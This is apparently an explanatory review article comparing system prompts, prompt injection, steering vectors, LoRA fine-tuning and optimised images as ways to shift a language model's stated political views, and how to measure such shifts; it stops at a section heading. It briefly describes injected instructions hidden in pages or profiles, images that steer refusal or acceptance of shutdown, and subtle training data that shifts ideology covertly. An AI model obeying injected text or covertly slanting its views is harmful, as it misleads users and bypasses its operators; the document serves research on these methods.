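# System prompts and prompt injection as baselines for changing language model behaviour

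## What prompts and perturbations change in a language model

A system prompt is text that the operator of a language model places before a conversation to set the model's role, rules and tone. It is the usual way to change how a model answers, partly because writing one takes a few minutes and no knowledge of machine learning. Researchers can also alter the numbers inside a model while it runs, retrain it, or adjust the pixels of an image that goes in with the question. They compute these changes, called perturbations, rather than writing them in words. Prompt injection uses words, as a system prompt does, but they come from someone without authority to instruct the model, who places them in material the model reads, such as a web page or a user profile.

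Prompts and perturbations can both shift a model's stated view, meaning the position it expresses when asked, whether or not it has an underlying belief. Comparing them requires a rough idea of which part of the model each one affects.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

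That computation runs through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and at each one it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers called activations. Each layer takes the activations from the layer before, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on a revised list. The model computes the probabilities from the last list. The weights, roughly eight billion numbers set by training, determine how each layer revises the activations. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model computes new activations for every text.

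A base model, which has had only its first round of training, continues the text it is given. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may add more questions about capitals, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only errors on the response count, so it learns to produce answers rather than imitate questions. Developers usually then train the model on people's preferences between answers.

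This training also sets the starting point for any attempt to shift a model's political views. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same 84 sentence openings to Llama 3.1 8B before and after such training. The base model took sides, sometimes left and sometimes right. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and it called abortion access a right. The tuned model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on abortion. Both gave much the same advice when the opening was about cooking steak. A tuned model asked about a tax will therefore probably set out arguments for and against. This evidence comes from one small model from 2024, and other models may well lean further in their default answers, but it does mean that an experimenter should record the unsteered score (the model's score before any change) rather than assume it.

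### How a chat becomes one sequence

Chat applications display separate messages, but the model's input is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* puts it. A chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and joins them into one string with special marker tokens in between.

Suppose an operator runs a debating-practice site and wants the model to argue for a land value tax. The chat template writes a marker for the system role, the operator's instruction, and an end marker. It wraps the user's question in the same way, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the programmer leaves out that final marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Markers also differ between models, and Hugging Face gives an example of two chat models that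 use quite different markers despite being built on the same Mistral 7B base. It warns that the wrong markers badly hurt performance, so anyone who tests a system prompt through the wrong template is testing a model that performs worse than it should.

Text from outside sources, such as web pages, enters the same token sequence as the operator's instructions. OpenAI's guide to the format of its open gpt-oss models describes five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, while the system message holds details such as the date and the amount of reasoning. In the guide's example, the model calls a weather function, and the function's output is added to the sequence as a tool message. A web page that the model fetches would arrive the same way. Role markers distinguish the operator's text from a stranger's, and training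 is supposed to teach the model which roles take priority.

### One aim, five methods

The debating site's aim, a model that argues for the land value tax, can serve to set five methods side by side.

The operator writes a one-sentence system prompt asking the model to argue in favour of the tax. This is a clean prompt, meaning an ordinary readable instruction with no machine-optimised text and no change to the model's internals. Prompt steering, which means changing behaviour through added input, also includes giving examples. The operator could paste in several sample answers that favour the tax and ask for more like them.

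In prompt injection, someone other than the operator puts a request for the same slant into a page, document or profile that the model will read. The wording may be identical to the operator's, in which case only the author and the position in the input sequence differ.

**A steering vector.** Here the operator leaves the text alone and adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2023 that took the difference in activations between two opposing prompts, and to a refinement in 2024 that averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. For the tax, the operator would collect answers that argue for it and answers that do not, run both sets through the model, and record the activations h at one layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

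v = mean(h, with the trait) − mean(h, without the trait)

During later conversations the program replaces h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The weights never change.

In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam steered a language model on 150 political prompts, some of them about taxes. Tam shifted the activations at layer 18 along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats, using changes 15–30% of the size of the existing activations. For the opening "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the leftward push produced a completion about benefits to 41 million workers, and the rightward push produced one about a yearly cost of $1,200 to the average family. As a side effect, even the weakest push made the model complete the Medicare opening with a quotation in which a real congressman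 predicted a massive tax increase, and Tam could find no source for it. A model steered to argue for the land value tax may likewise invent economists who support it.

The choice of direction matters too. Tam used a direction learned by a classifier instead of the difference of averages, because the classifier's direction separated the parties' tweets much better. The usual measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores above a randomly chosen Democratic one, which was 0.945 for the classifier and 0.715 for the averages. But a direction that separates texts well may not steer well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of both detection and steering, found classifier directions among the best at detecting a concept and close to the worst at producing it. Tam's examples show that a classifier direction can change a model's answers, but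 not that it is the best direction available.

Researchers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Tam's version expanded the 4,096 numbers at layer 18 into 32,768 features, with 64 active for any one input. Each feature has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector. Researchers don't need to collect examples of the trait beforehand, but they do have to work out what each feature represents. Tam read the thirty tweets that activated each leading feature most strongly and identified five features with recognisable political content, including one concerned with crime and inflation. All five were inactive in the tuned model on the 84 openings, so a feature that sorts tweets neatly may play no part in the answers a user gets.

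In **fine-tuning**, the operator trains the model further on questions and answers that favour the tax, which changes the model's weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the standard alternative that takes fewer computing resources. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. The program then uses W + BA in place of the weight matrix W, where B and A are the added matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A of rank 16 together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The original weights stay unchanged. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) used this method to produce a model that writes polarised political comments on a single data-centre graphics card. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025),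 which tried to steer models towards political ideologies with both a system prompt and LoRA, needed only a 16 GB card.

Training a model on answers about economics can also change its answers on other topics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and passed OpenAI's moderation. Both models also shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which appeared in the training data. Training on a third set of answers, which they wrote to be balanced, moved the model somewhat to the right. They also saw the shift spread to other topics when they used LoRA to train Gemma-3, an open model from Google.

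**An optimised image** can have much the same effect as a steering vector on a model that accepts pictures along with text. *VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) computes images that produce activations similar to those the vector would produce, and one image works across many questions. The paper tested this on two open models and three traits (refusing requests, agreeing with the user, accepting shutdown), so an image that makes a model favour a land value tax is an extrapolation from its results. Making the image requires access to the model's internals, but using it does not. *VISOR++* (2025) reports a single image that works on two models of different design.

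Phute and Balakrishnan briefly compared prompts, vectors and images by the access they require, how readable they are and how people distribute them. The table below extends their comparison to all five methods.

| Method | Who can apply it | Access it needs | Where the change sits | Can a person read it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | The system message | Text before the conversation | Yes | Delete the text |
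| Injected text | Anyone whose text reaches the model | A source the model reads | A page, file or profile | Yes, once found | Delete it from the source and the chat |
| Steering vector | Whoever runs the model | Activations at run time | A list of numbers, plus code | No | Stop adding it |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | A holder of the weights, or a customer of a tuning service | Weights or tuning service | Added matrices | No | Unload the matrices |
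| Optimised image | Anyone who can supply an image | Internals to make it, none to use it | Pixels | No | Take out the image |

Some of the table entries need qualification. The operator can read a system prompt, but the user does not normally receive it, as the RLHF Book notes. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate matrices to unload, so the operator needs a copy of the old weights to undo the change.

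### Why a new method needs a baseline

Suppose a steering vector raises a model's agreement with the land value tax from 40 to 70 on a scale of 100, and the sentence "Argue in favour of a land value tax" raises the same model's score to 75. The vector's 30-point gain then shows only that the view can be changed, which the sentence shows without a data set or access to the activations. The sentence is the baseline, the simple method that a new method must beat to justify its extra requirements. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), a post by *AxBench*'s lead author, makes it a rule to "always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline".

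Prompting is also a natural baseline for activation steering because a prompt changes activations too. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat prompting as a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself. Wu and colleagues, who criticised earlier tests of steering for covering few methods at toy scale, compared prompting and fine-tuning with newer techniques on 500 concepts and found that prompting performed best. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar overall result, though activation steering could match prompting on the broadest behaviours it tested. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders. Prompting won't necessarily win every comparison, but these results make it hard to take seriously an evaluation that compares steering only with the unsteered model.

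Defenders of steering vectors sometimes point out that vectors need few resources to run. Wu calculated the memory use for a typical model with seven billion weights and a context of about 4,000 tokens. A 100-token prompt adds roughly 2.5% to the memory the conversation takes up, LoRA matrices of rank 8 add 0.39%, and a steering vector adds about 0.02%. The vector's saving is small in absolute terms and shrinks as conversations grow longer, and using a vector requires extra files and engineering.

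A prompt baseline has to be fair, because a weak prompt makes any competing method look good. Phute and Balakrishnan compared their images with one fixed sentence for each trait and direction, taken from earlier work. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, which is a harder test. For fine-tuning, Graham and colleagues used an even more closely matched baseline. They put five of the training examples into the untrained model's system prompt and compared the resulting shift with the shift after training. The prompt moved the model in the same direction as training, but less far. Because both methods used the same material, the difference between the two shifts is a reasonable estimate of what the training added.

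Strength is only part of what a buyer, an auditor or a worried user would want to know. A vector no stronger than a sentence might still be harder for an injected instruction to override, or harder for anyone to notice. The comparison therefore turns on three questions:

- How strong is the change? That is, how far does the stated view move from the unsteered score, and does the answer keep its coherence, meaning that it stays fluent and relevant?
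- How visible is it to the user, to the operator, and to an outsider who has only the model's answers?
- How reversible is it, and does the old behaviour come back once someone has taken the change out?

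## How a system prompt alters the model's internal computation

A system prompt changes a model's answers without changing its weights. It does so through attention, the part of each layer that mixes in information from earlier tokens.

### How earlier text reaches later tokens

In attention, the model multiplies each token's activations by three weight matrices to get three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the token's own key and the key of each earlier token. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result is high when the lists match well. The model converts the dot products into shares that add up to one, averages the values according to those shares, and adds a transformed version of the average to the token's activations. A second component, the MLP (multilayer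 perceptron), then revises each token's activations separately, so a prompt can affect later tokens only through attention, as Heyman and Vandeputte point out.

Suppose the debating site's system prompt is "Argue in favour of a land value tax", and a user asks whether the tax would hurt farmers. The prompt comes first, and each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's keys and values are the same whatever the user asks. Those values affect the activations at the question's tokens, and both affect the activations at the answer's tokens. By the last layer, the activations differ from what they would have been without the prompt, and so do the probabilities for the next token. If the answer opens in favour of the tax, those opening words become part of the text and make later words more likely to favour it too.

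Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, work through a simplified form of attention that skips the conversion into shares. In that form, the prompt's contribution to a later token with query q is

Σ (q · kⱼ) uⱼ

where the sum runs over the prompt's tokens, and kⱼ and uⱼ are the key and value of prompt token j. The keys and values belong to the prompt, but q belongs to the later token, so one prompt makes a different addition at every token it affects. In a real model the shares complicate this a little, because whatever share goes to the prompt is no longer available for the rest of the conversation.

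### Subtracting the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte measured these additions in small open models. They first generated a response with a steering prompt. Then they ran the question and that response through the model twice, with and without the steering prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The response has to be identical in both runs because otherwise the difference would partly reflect different words.

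For the i-th token of the response, at a given layer, they write the activations under prompting as

hᵢ (with the prompt) = hᵢ (without the prompt) + Δᵢ

where the change Δᵢ depends on the steering prompt, the original question and the response up to that token. They call the usual steering method, hᵢ′ = hᵢ + αv, constant activation steering, because v and α are the same for every token.

The prompting equation is true by definition, because any two lists of numbers of equal length differ by some third list. Describing a prompt as a form of activation steering therefore only changes the notation, unless we also examine the properties of Δᵢ.

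Prompting would reduce to constant steering if all the Δᵢ at a layer were multiples of one vector (the single-direction assumption) and the same size (the equal-strength assumption). Heyman and Vandeputte found that the equal-strength assumption fails. In Llama 3.2 3B, prompts that asked for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) changed some tokens strongly and barely changed others. They saw similar patterns for other traits and models. The strong changes tended to fall on sentence-ending punctuation and on what they call branching points, where the response could still turn towards or away from the trait.

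An invented example shows what this means in practice. Imagine that an answer contains the four tokens "tax", "is", "fair" and a full stop, and that all the changes happen to lie along one direction:

| | "tax" | "is" | "fair" | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering adds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The prompt adds | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The prompt and constant steering each add 4.0 in total. The prompt adds the most at "is", where the activations determine the next word, which could be "fair" or "unfair". Constant steering adds half as much as the prompt there, but ten times as much at "tax", where the next word is nearly certain. Doubling α would match the prompt at "is" but would raise the addition at "tax" to twenty times the prompt's. Adding too much at tokens like "tax" may be one reason why strong constant steering damages coherence. In the simplified attention formula,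 a single prompt token with a value of size 2 would produce the prompt's uneven additions if its key had dot products of 0.05, 1.0, 0.05 and 0.9 with the four queries.

Some of the unevenness probably also comes from the method of measurement, because both runs contain the whole response up to the current token. Once an answer reads "The land value tax is fair because", a model without the prompt would also be likely to continue with a reason in favour, so the prompt makes little difference at that point. Δᵢ measures only what the prompt adds to the effect of the earlier words in the response, so it can be small even if the prompt influenced those words.

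The changes are uneven across layers as well. Heyman and Vandeputte separated the total change accumulated by a given layer from the part that arises within that layer. Some layers added almost no change except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with layers that added more. The total levelled off around the middle of the network. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen for steering in earlier work on personality traits was at or just after the last layer in which the prompt made a large contribution. This is some evidence that prompts and steering vectors act on the same part of the computation, even though they distribute their effects differently over the tokens.

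### A token-specific replacement

If the strength of a prompt's effect follows a pattern, a simpler rule might reproduce it. Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the equal-strength assumption with a weaker one, that the right strength at each token can be worked out from that token's own activations. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) uses

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v

with λ(hᵢ) = max(0, w · hᵢ + b)

The list w, the number b and v all come from training. The dot product with w works much like the match between query and key in attention. When it is low, λ is zero and the program does not change the token. The operator can still strengthen or weaken the whole effect with α.

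For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined five instructions that ask for the trait with 20 questions, and the model wrote ten responses to each combination, or 1,000 per trait. Another language model graded the responses, and they discarded any that scored below half the maximum for the trait or for coherence. They then adjusted w, b and v to bring the activations without the prompt, plus the replacement's additions, as close as possible to the activations with the prompt. In a second version, they trained the replacement to make the prompted response more probable, regardless of the activations in between. Because the replacement is trained only on cases where the prompt worked, it can in principle do better than the prompt does on average, and it matched or beat prompting on some benchmarks.

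To find out whether the replacement resembles prompting internally or merely gives similar answers, they computed a relative error at each layer:

relative error = size of (prompt's change − other method's change) ÷ size of the prompt's change

A relative error of 0 means the method copies the prompt's change exactly, and 1 means it does no better than leaving the model unsteered. In the invented example, constant steering misses the prompt's change by 0.9 at "tax", where that change is 0.1, so the relative error is 9, compared with 0.5 at "is". A method can easily score above 1 by adding too much where the prompt adds almost nothing.

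This did happen at the steered layer in a test of constant steering on a single layer of Llama 3.2 3B. In later layers the error fell below 1, and by layer 26, ten layers after the steered one, the pattern of strongly and weakly affected tokens had begun to resemble the prompt's. Constant steering at every layer, trained to match the prompt's activations, also ended up fairly close to them. So a change that is the same for every token can come to vary between tokens in later layers, and the mismatch at the steered layer overstates how much the two methods differ by the end.

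The most faithful method was the PSR that acts at every layer and learns to match activations. Heyman and Vandeputte compared its error with the error between equivalent prompts, meaning different instructions that ask for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards, the PSR was clearly closer to a given prompt than another equivalent prompt was. The PSR learned from all five instructions for the trait, so part of its advantage may come from averaging out differences of wording. An average of five things usually lies closer to each of them than they lie to one another.

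The comparison also shows that two sentences a reader would treat as the same instruction change the model's activations in measurably different ways. The difference is larger than the error of a good mechanical copy.

The single-direction assumption worked well for personality traits but not for all the instructions in IFEval, a benchmark of format and language requirements such as answering without commas. For several of those instruction types, training barely reduced the gap between the activations produced by the replacement and those produced by the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that changes along one direction cannot capture what the prompt does in such cases. They also limit their claim to single instructions. An operator's system prompt may run to several pages and combine a role, a tone and a dozen rules, and its effect may not be the sum of a separate vector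 for each instruction.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Any prompt's effect can be written as additions to the model's activations. But in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, almost surely no prompt can produce the activations that a steering vector produces.

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Each prompt gives one point in the continuous space of activations at a given layer and position. These points fill almost none of the space, so adding a vector to one has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. Mishra and colleagues show that this remains true of vectors computed as a difference of averages, which depend on the same weights as the activations do. A vector can be constructed to hit another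 prompt's activations at one token, but the two sequences then almost surely separate at the next token. In tests on three open models, Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts with an algorithm that recovers text from activations, and by placing many examples before the question, but found none.

The theorem concerns exact equality, so even a vector too small to change a single word of the answer would give the model activations that no prompt produces. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a prompt with nearly the same activations, or one with quite different activations and the same answer. Safety researchers often show that a steering vector makes a model misbehave and conclude that some prompt must be able to do the same. The proof rules out that inference, so the conclusion needs separate evidence from prompts.

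### Prompts as evidence, vectors as a change of starting point

Prompting and activation steering leave different traces in the activations but often have similar effects on the answer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that this is because both shift the model's belief in a latent concept, such as a persona it might be playing. "Belief" here means a probability inferred from the model's output. They argue that examples in a prompt add evidence that raises or lowers this probability, while a steering vector changes the prior, which is the probability before any evidence.

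They express the probability as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the concept applies divided by the chance that it does not. On this scale the two influences simply add up:

log-odds = b + aα + γN^(1−d)

The term b is the starting point, α is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and d makes each additional example count less than the one before.

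Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at log-odds of −4 for giving the persona's answer, a probability of 1.8%. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 12%. Examples that add another 2 raise it to 50%, and 2 more raise it to 88%. Adding 2 therefore raises the probability by 10 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and 38 in the middle. This explains the sudden changes that researchers see when they gradually add examples or increase the steering strength. It also means that comparing methods by percentage points can mislead. A vector tested on a model with an unsteered score of 2% may look weaker than a prompt tested on one that starts at 40%, even if both add the same amount to the log-odds.

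To test the theory, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would give, while steering the model at various strengths. They fitted the formula to part of the data and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personas. With four adjustable constants and a smooth curve from near 0 to near 1, the correlation would probably be high even if the theory were only roughly right. A harder test is to predict how many examples it takes, at each steering strength, for the persona's answer to become the more likely one. The correlation on this test was 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

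The evidence covers a narrower range of prompts than the theory does. Under the theory, a written instruction should also count as evidence for a concept, but the experiments used long runs of worked examples, and the formula has no term for how strongly a sentence such as "Argue in favour of a land value tax" counts. Most of the tests involved two possible answers, whereas a stated view on taxation can shift in many directions. At large steering strengths the formula breaks down and the answers approach chance. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. Within those limits, the theory is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements, because it describes the probability of an answer and does not specify how the change is spread over tokens and layers.

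### Prompts as temporary changes to the weights

Dherin and colleagues relate prompting to fine-tuning. They prove that a model with a prompt gives the same output as it would without the prompt if its weights were changed in a particular way.

The simplest case has one layer. Let x be the output of attention for some token without the prompt, and let δ be what the prompt adds, so that the MLP receives x + δ. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. To get the same result without the prompt, W needs a correction ΔW such that

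(W + ΔW)x = W(x + δ)

The smallest correction that achieves this is

ΔW = (Wδ)xᵀ / (x · x)

Multiplying ΔW by x gives Wδ, exactly the missing part. The correction ΔW is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one. LoRA also adds a low-rank correction, BA, usually of somewhat higher rank.

The equation describes a different calculation that would have given the same result. The model never computes this correction, and its stored weights never change. The correction depends on x and δ, which vary from token to token, whereas a LoRA update is the same for every token. Combining the corrections into one lasting update requires a further approximation. In full models, where each layer adds its result to its input, an exact match also requires an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues note strongly resembles a steering vector.

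They confirmed the equivalence in a ten-layer network trained to fit linear relationships, with differences of about one part in a million. It was still unclear whether the equivalence holds for the models people use, which have a more complicated MLP and lack some of the parameters in the original proof. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and several other model families. They also tested it with an ordinary instruction, asking instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they calculated corrections to the model's parameters that replaced the instruction and all the words so far, then ran the corrected model with no earlier text. They report almost the same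 next-token probabilities as with the prompt, and the same generated text.

Goldwaser and colleagues, however, had to run the model with the prompt and record its activations before they could calculate the corrections. Their theory can therefore restate what a prompt did, but it can't predict what a new prompt will do. They also say that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that they chose theirs partly for simplicity. Heyman and Vandeputte had a similar problem with vectors. Their constant and token-specific methods both came close to the prompt's activations when applied at every layer, but the two methods learned vectors for the same layer that pointed in quite different directions, so neither vector can be taken as the prompt's own mechanism.

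An operator can understand the instruction "Argue in favour of a land value tax" by reading it, which is an advantage over a list of 4,096 numbers. But the operator has to run the prompt and score the answers to find out how strongly the model will respond, at which points in an answer, and whether a rewording that looks harmless will weaken the effect.

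## Measuring how far a system prompt moves a model's stated views

Experimenters measure a system prompt's effect on a model's stated views by comparing the model's answers with and without the prompt. But answers also change when someone rewords, translates or repeats the question, so experimenters need to know how large those changes are before attributing a shift to the prompt.

### The procedure

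For the debating site's prompt, "Argue in favour of a land value tax", a test could run as follows.

1. Choose the questions. Some should be statements in favour of the tax and some against it, because a model may tend to agree with whatever statement it gets. Add questions on subjects that the system prompt never mentions.
2. Record the unsteered answers.
3. Add the system prompt and change nothing else.
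4. Repeat with other wordings of the questions and of the system prompt, and collect several answers to each combination.
5. Score all the answers in the same way. Anyone who grades them should not know which answers came from the model with the prompt.
6. Report the shift, which is the average score with the prompt minus the average unsteered score, and report how much it varies across wordings and samples.

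An empty system message does not guarantee that the model has no instructions, because some chat templates insert a default system prompt if the experimenter supplies none. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) used "You are a helpful assistant" as their control, which at least makes the starting point explicit.

For the fourth step, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) lists useful things to vary: the language, the phrasing of the instruction, the format of the answer options, the text before the question and the wording of any persona. Few experimenters can test every combination. They most often leave out variations in the wording of the system prompt, which matter a great deal when the prompt is a baseline.

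Suppose a model scores 60 for the land value tax without steering, and five wordings of the same instruction raise the score to 90, 84, 71, 88 and 77. The shifts are 30, 24, 11, 28 and 17 points, with an average of 22. A steering vector that adds 20 points would shift the score 9 points more than the third wording and 10 points less than the first. An experimenter who tests only one wording could therefore report in good faith that steering has a larger effect than prompting, or a smaller one.

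The spread across repeated answers is separate from the shift between prompts. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures both by having models answer a standard questionnaire on moral values while playing different characters. It defines moral robustness as the stability of the scores when the same character answers again, and moral susceptibility as the change in scores from one character to another. A model could be high in both if its scores changed a lot between characters but stayed nearly the same each time it played a given one. If robustness is low, a difference between two characters may be partly due to chance.

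### The forced-choice score

The simplest score comes from questions with two permitted answers. The experimenter picks one as the target and takes the model's probabilities for the two answers at the point where it is about to reply:

score = 100 × P(target) / (P(target) + P(opposite))

Suppose the question is whether the country should adopt a land value tax, with "yes" as the target. Without a system prompt, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.20. The score is 100 × 0.30 / 0.50, or 60. With the system prompt, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, so the score is 90 and the shift is 30 points.

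The prompt added about 1.8 on the log-odds scale from Bigelow and colleagues' theory. The same addition would raise an unsteered score of 90 only to 98, so it helps to report log-odds alongside points when unsteered scores differ widely.

Dividing by P(target) + P(opposite) leaves every other possible reply out of the score. In the example, "yes" and "no" together have a probability of 0.50, and the other 0.50 is spread over refusals, qualifications and stray words. A model with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 would also score 60, even though it would answer "yes" or "no" only 5% of the time unless forced to choose. The experimenter should therefore report the sum next to the score. Models can also favour whichever option comes first, so the experimenter should present the options in both orders and average the results.

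Some companies don't give customers the probabilities, and a model that writes out its reasoning first has no single point at which to read them. The experimenter can then sample replies and count the answers. If 18 of 30 replies are "yes" and 12 are "no", the score is again 60, with a standard error of about 9 points for that question. Averaging over many questions reduces the error.

The formula extends to finer scales. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked for a digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and, in one experiment, rescaled the probabilities of the seven digits to add up to one. The same scoring works whether the change came from a sentence, a steering vector or an optimised image, so their effects can be compared.

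### Forced choice or open answers

A forced-choice question measures which option a model picks when it has to pick one. People rarely ask questions in that form, and the view the model picks may not appear in an ordinary conversation.

Röttger and colleagues made this objection well known in 2024 with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* Researchers had been giving language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. According to the summary in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the test on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They found that the models often refused or stayed neutral with multiple choice, while the open-ended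 answers were more expressive, more right-leaning and more libertarian. Both models are long out of date, so the direction of that difference is only of historical interest, but the finding that the format can change the result still applies.

Open-ended answers have to be graded, and the grading scheme affects what counts as a shift. The Washington Post put political questions to six models in 2026 and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. The small Llama model that Tam tested gave mostly neutral answers, so its default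 is a poor guide to how a current commercial model would score without steering.

These defaults also limit the effect a system prompt can show. A prompt that asks for left-leaning arguments can raise GPT-5.5's share of such answers by at most 20 percentage points, and Gemini's by at most 93. The percentage of one-sided answers also misses changes of degree, because an answer that gives both sides counts the same whether it splits the space evenly or gives one side only a single sentence.

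People can also judge slant directly, though this costs more. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans and Democrats agreed on the direction, but Republicans perceived a stronger slant. The same mix of people should therefore rate both the steered and unsteered answers. If Republicans rated the unsteered answers and Democrats rated the steered ones, the study would measure a shift even if the answers were identical.

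Using both forced-choice and open-ended questions is safest. The forced-choice score takes little enough compute to repeat over hundreds of wordings, and a smaller set of open answers shows whether users would notice the shift. Open answers can also reveal a loss of coherence, which a single digit or "yes" can't.

### How much wording matters

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of grammar alone. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) and rewrote them without changing the meaning. One statement is that organisers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the entrance. Its rewrites include a passive version, one that begins "It is the vaccination certificate that", and one that replaces "request" with "make a request for". Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 and 14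 billion rated every version 30 times on the seven-point scale.

This design separates the sources of variation. For the smaller Gemma model, answers to two different policy statements typically differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points on the scale. Answers to two versions of the same statement, with different grammar but the same meaning, differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the type of rewrite. Two answers to exactly the same prompt differed by 0.2 to 0.4. Larger models were steadier. In Qwen3 14B, the variances that Huang and colleagues report imply a typical difference of at most 0.6 points between versions.

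On this scale from 1 to 7, a difference of 0.6 to 1.2 points is equivalent to 10 to 20 points out of 100. Changing the grammar of a single question could therefore shift the answer as much as a moderately effective system prompt does. Averaging over many questions greatly reduces this effect. If rewording moves the answer to each of 50 questions by about 15 points in unrelated directions, the average moves by only about 2. Averaging doesn't protect against a phrase that appears in every question, such as "Only give one choice", because the phrase may push all the answers the same way.

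Rewrites that reversed the meaning caused more problems. The statements came from a 2024 data set by Ceron and colleagues, which included two reversed versions of each, one that adds "not" and one that replaces a key word with its opposite. Huang and colleagues checked whether the model's stance reversed as well. They counted only pairs where the stance was clear for both statements, with the uncertainty interval entirely outside a narrow neutral band. The small Gemma model failed to reverse its stance in up to 27% of these pairs. It could agree with a policy and also agree that the policy should not exist. If all the statements in a test favour the land value tax, a prompt that merely makes the model more agreeable will seem to make it favour the tax.

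The larger models failed less often, but some of this apparent robustness came from their answers moving towards the middle of the scale. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma took a clear stance in slightly more than half of cases, while the smaller one did so in nearly all.

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model rewording takes effect. They ran the model on the reworded statement and, one layer at a time, replaced its activations at the last token before the answer with those from the original statement. Replacing the outputs of middle and late layers restored the original ratings most. This is weaker evidence about location than it appears, because the last layer's output at that token determines the answer's probabilities. Replacing it would restore the original ratings wherever the change arose.

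### How much language matters

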